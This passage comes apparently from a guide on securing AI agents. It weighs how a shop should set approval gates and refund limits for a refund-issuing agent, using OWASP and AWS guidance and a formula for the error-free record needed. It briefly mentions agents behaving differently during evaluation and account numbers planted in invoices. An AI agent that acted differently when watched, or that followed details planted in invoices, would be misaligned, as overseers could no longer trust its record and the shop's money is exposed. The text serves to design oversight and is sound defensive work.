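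Two failures together are much less likely than one only if they have separate causes. A thief who steals a bag may get both the laptop and the phone, and if the phone is unlocked, can pass both the login and the step-up. The manager in C would then see a genuine return and a fresh proof of identity. A waiting period for new bank accounts, with a notice sent to another contact point, would give the customer a chance to object.

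The shop can lose money even when every step works as intended. The false claim in B passes them all, and the shop can lose up to $250 per customer in 30 days this way. If a component stops working, the design refuses payments, which protects the shop's money but makes customers wait.

### Should gates tighten or loosen?

Suppose the agent has issued small refunds for a year without a known mistake, and the shop's owner wants it to handle larger ones. One view is that an agent with more authority needs stricter gates, because each mistake costs more and attackers have more to gain. The agencies warn that greater autonomy worsens the effects of design flaws and incomplete oversight. They advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise reversibility over efficiency.

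OWASP has a similar principle called least agency, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as granting only the minimum autonomy needed for safe, bounded tasks. A good record does not show that an agent can safely have more autonomy, because last year's refunds were small, the model may have changed since, and the agencies note that agents can behave differently during evaluation.

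The opposing view is that gates cause problems of their own. Unnecessary prompts tire reviewers and lead many people to turn the prompts off. If an agent could never gain more freedom through a good record, the shop would keep paying people to approve refunds that are almost always correct. The agencies' guidance also supports this view, as it recommends increasing autonomy in stages and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's access.

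AWS accepts standing approvals for routine operations if each approval covers a specific command, pattern of arguments or resource and the company can revoke it. High-risk operations should either be ineligible for standing approval or need regular reconfirmation. AWS rules out approvals that cover every future operation of a type, because they remove human oversight of all those operations.

How long a record would the shop need? Let *L* be the most that one wrong refund could cost and *r* the average loss per refund that the shop will accept. The error rate must then be below *r* ÷ *L*. If the shop has checked *n* refunds and found no errors, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, so it needs

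*n* ≈ 3*L* ÷ *r*

If the shop accepts a loss of $0.50 per refund, a $500 limit requires about 3,000 refunds without an error, and a $4,000 limit requires 24,000. If the shop found one error, the $500 limit would require about 4,700 refunds. Both sides are therefore partly right, because the shop can relax its checks on refunds of a given size as evidence accumulates, but needs more evidence to raise the limit.

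The calculation assumes that somebody checked the refunds against independent facts, such as warehouse records. Approvals don't count as evidence that the refunds were correct, because a tired manager may approve every request without checking it. The calculation also assumes that the refunds resemble the ones the agent will handle next. Thousands of $40 refunds are weak evidence about $4,000 payouts to new accounts, which attract different customers and better-prepared thieves.

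The formula is an even weaker guide to deliberate attacks. An attacker can wait until the limit rises, and a year without attacks is no evidence of how the agent would handle one. The agencies recommend trust scores that fall when an agent behaves abnormally. Such scores could help the shop react to trouble, but a high score built on small, legitimate refunds would be a poor reason to permit a large one. To learn how the agent handles attacks, the shop would have to run its own attacks on the current model, using current methods.

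A good record could therefore justify raising the automatic refund limit from $100 to $200, since the manager's review of refunds in that range mostly catches ordinary mistakes. It would not justify removing the controls that keep the payment key from the agent and prevent it from accepting account numbers from invoices. Those controls protect against events that are rare in any record, and most of them add little work to each request once the shop has built them.

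According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, OWASP's 2026 framework for governing agents compares how far a company has deployed its agents with how well it can oversee them, and marks the worst mismatches in red. By this standard, the shop should not raise the limit while nobody has time to check a sample of refunds, however good the agent's record looks.

If the shop raises the limit, it should also write a rule for lowering it. The shop could return to $100 after any wrongful refund above that amount and keep the lower limit until somebody has found the cause. It could also return to $100 whenever it changes the model or gives the agent a new tool, because the old record comes from a different system.
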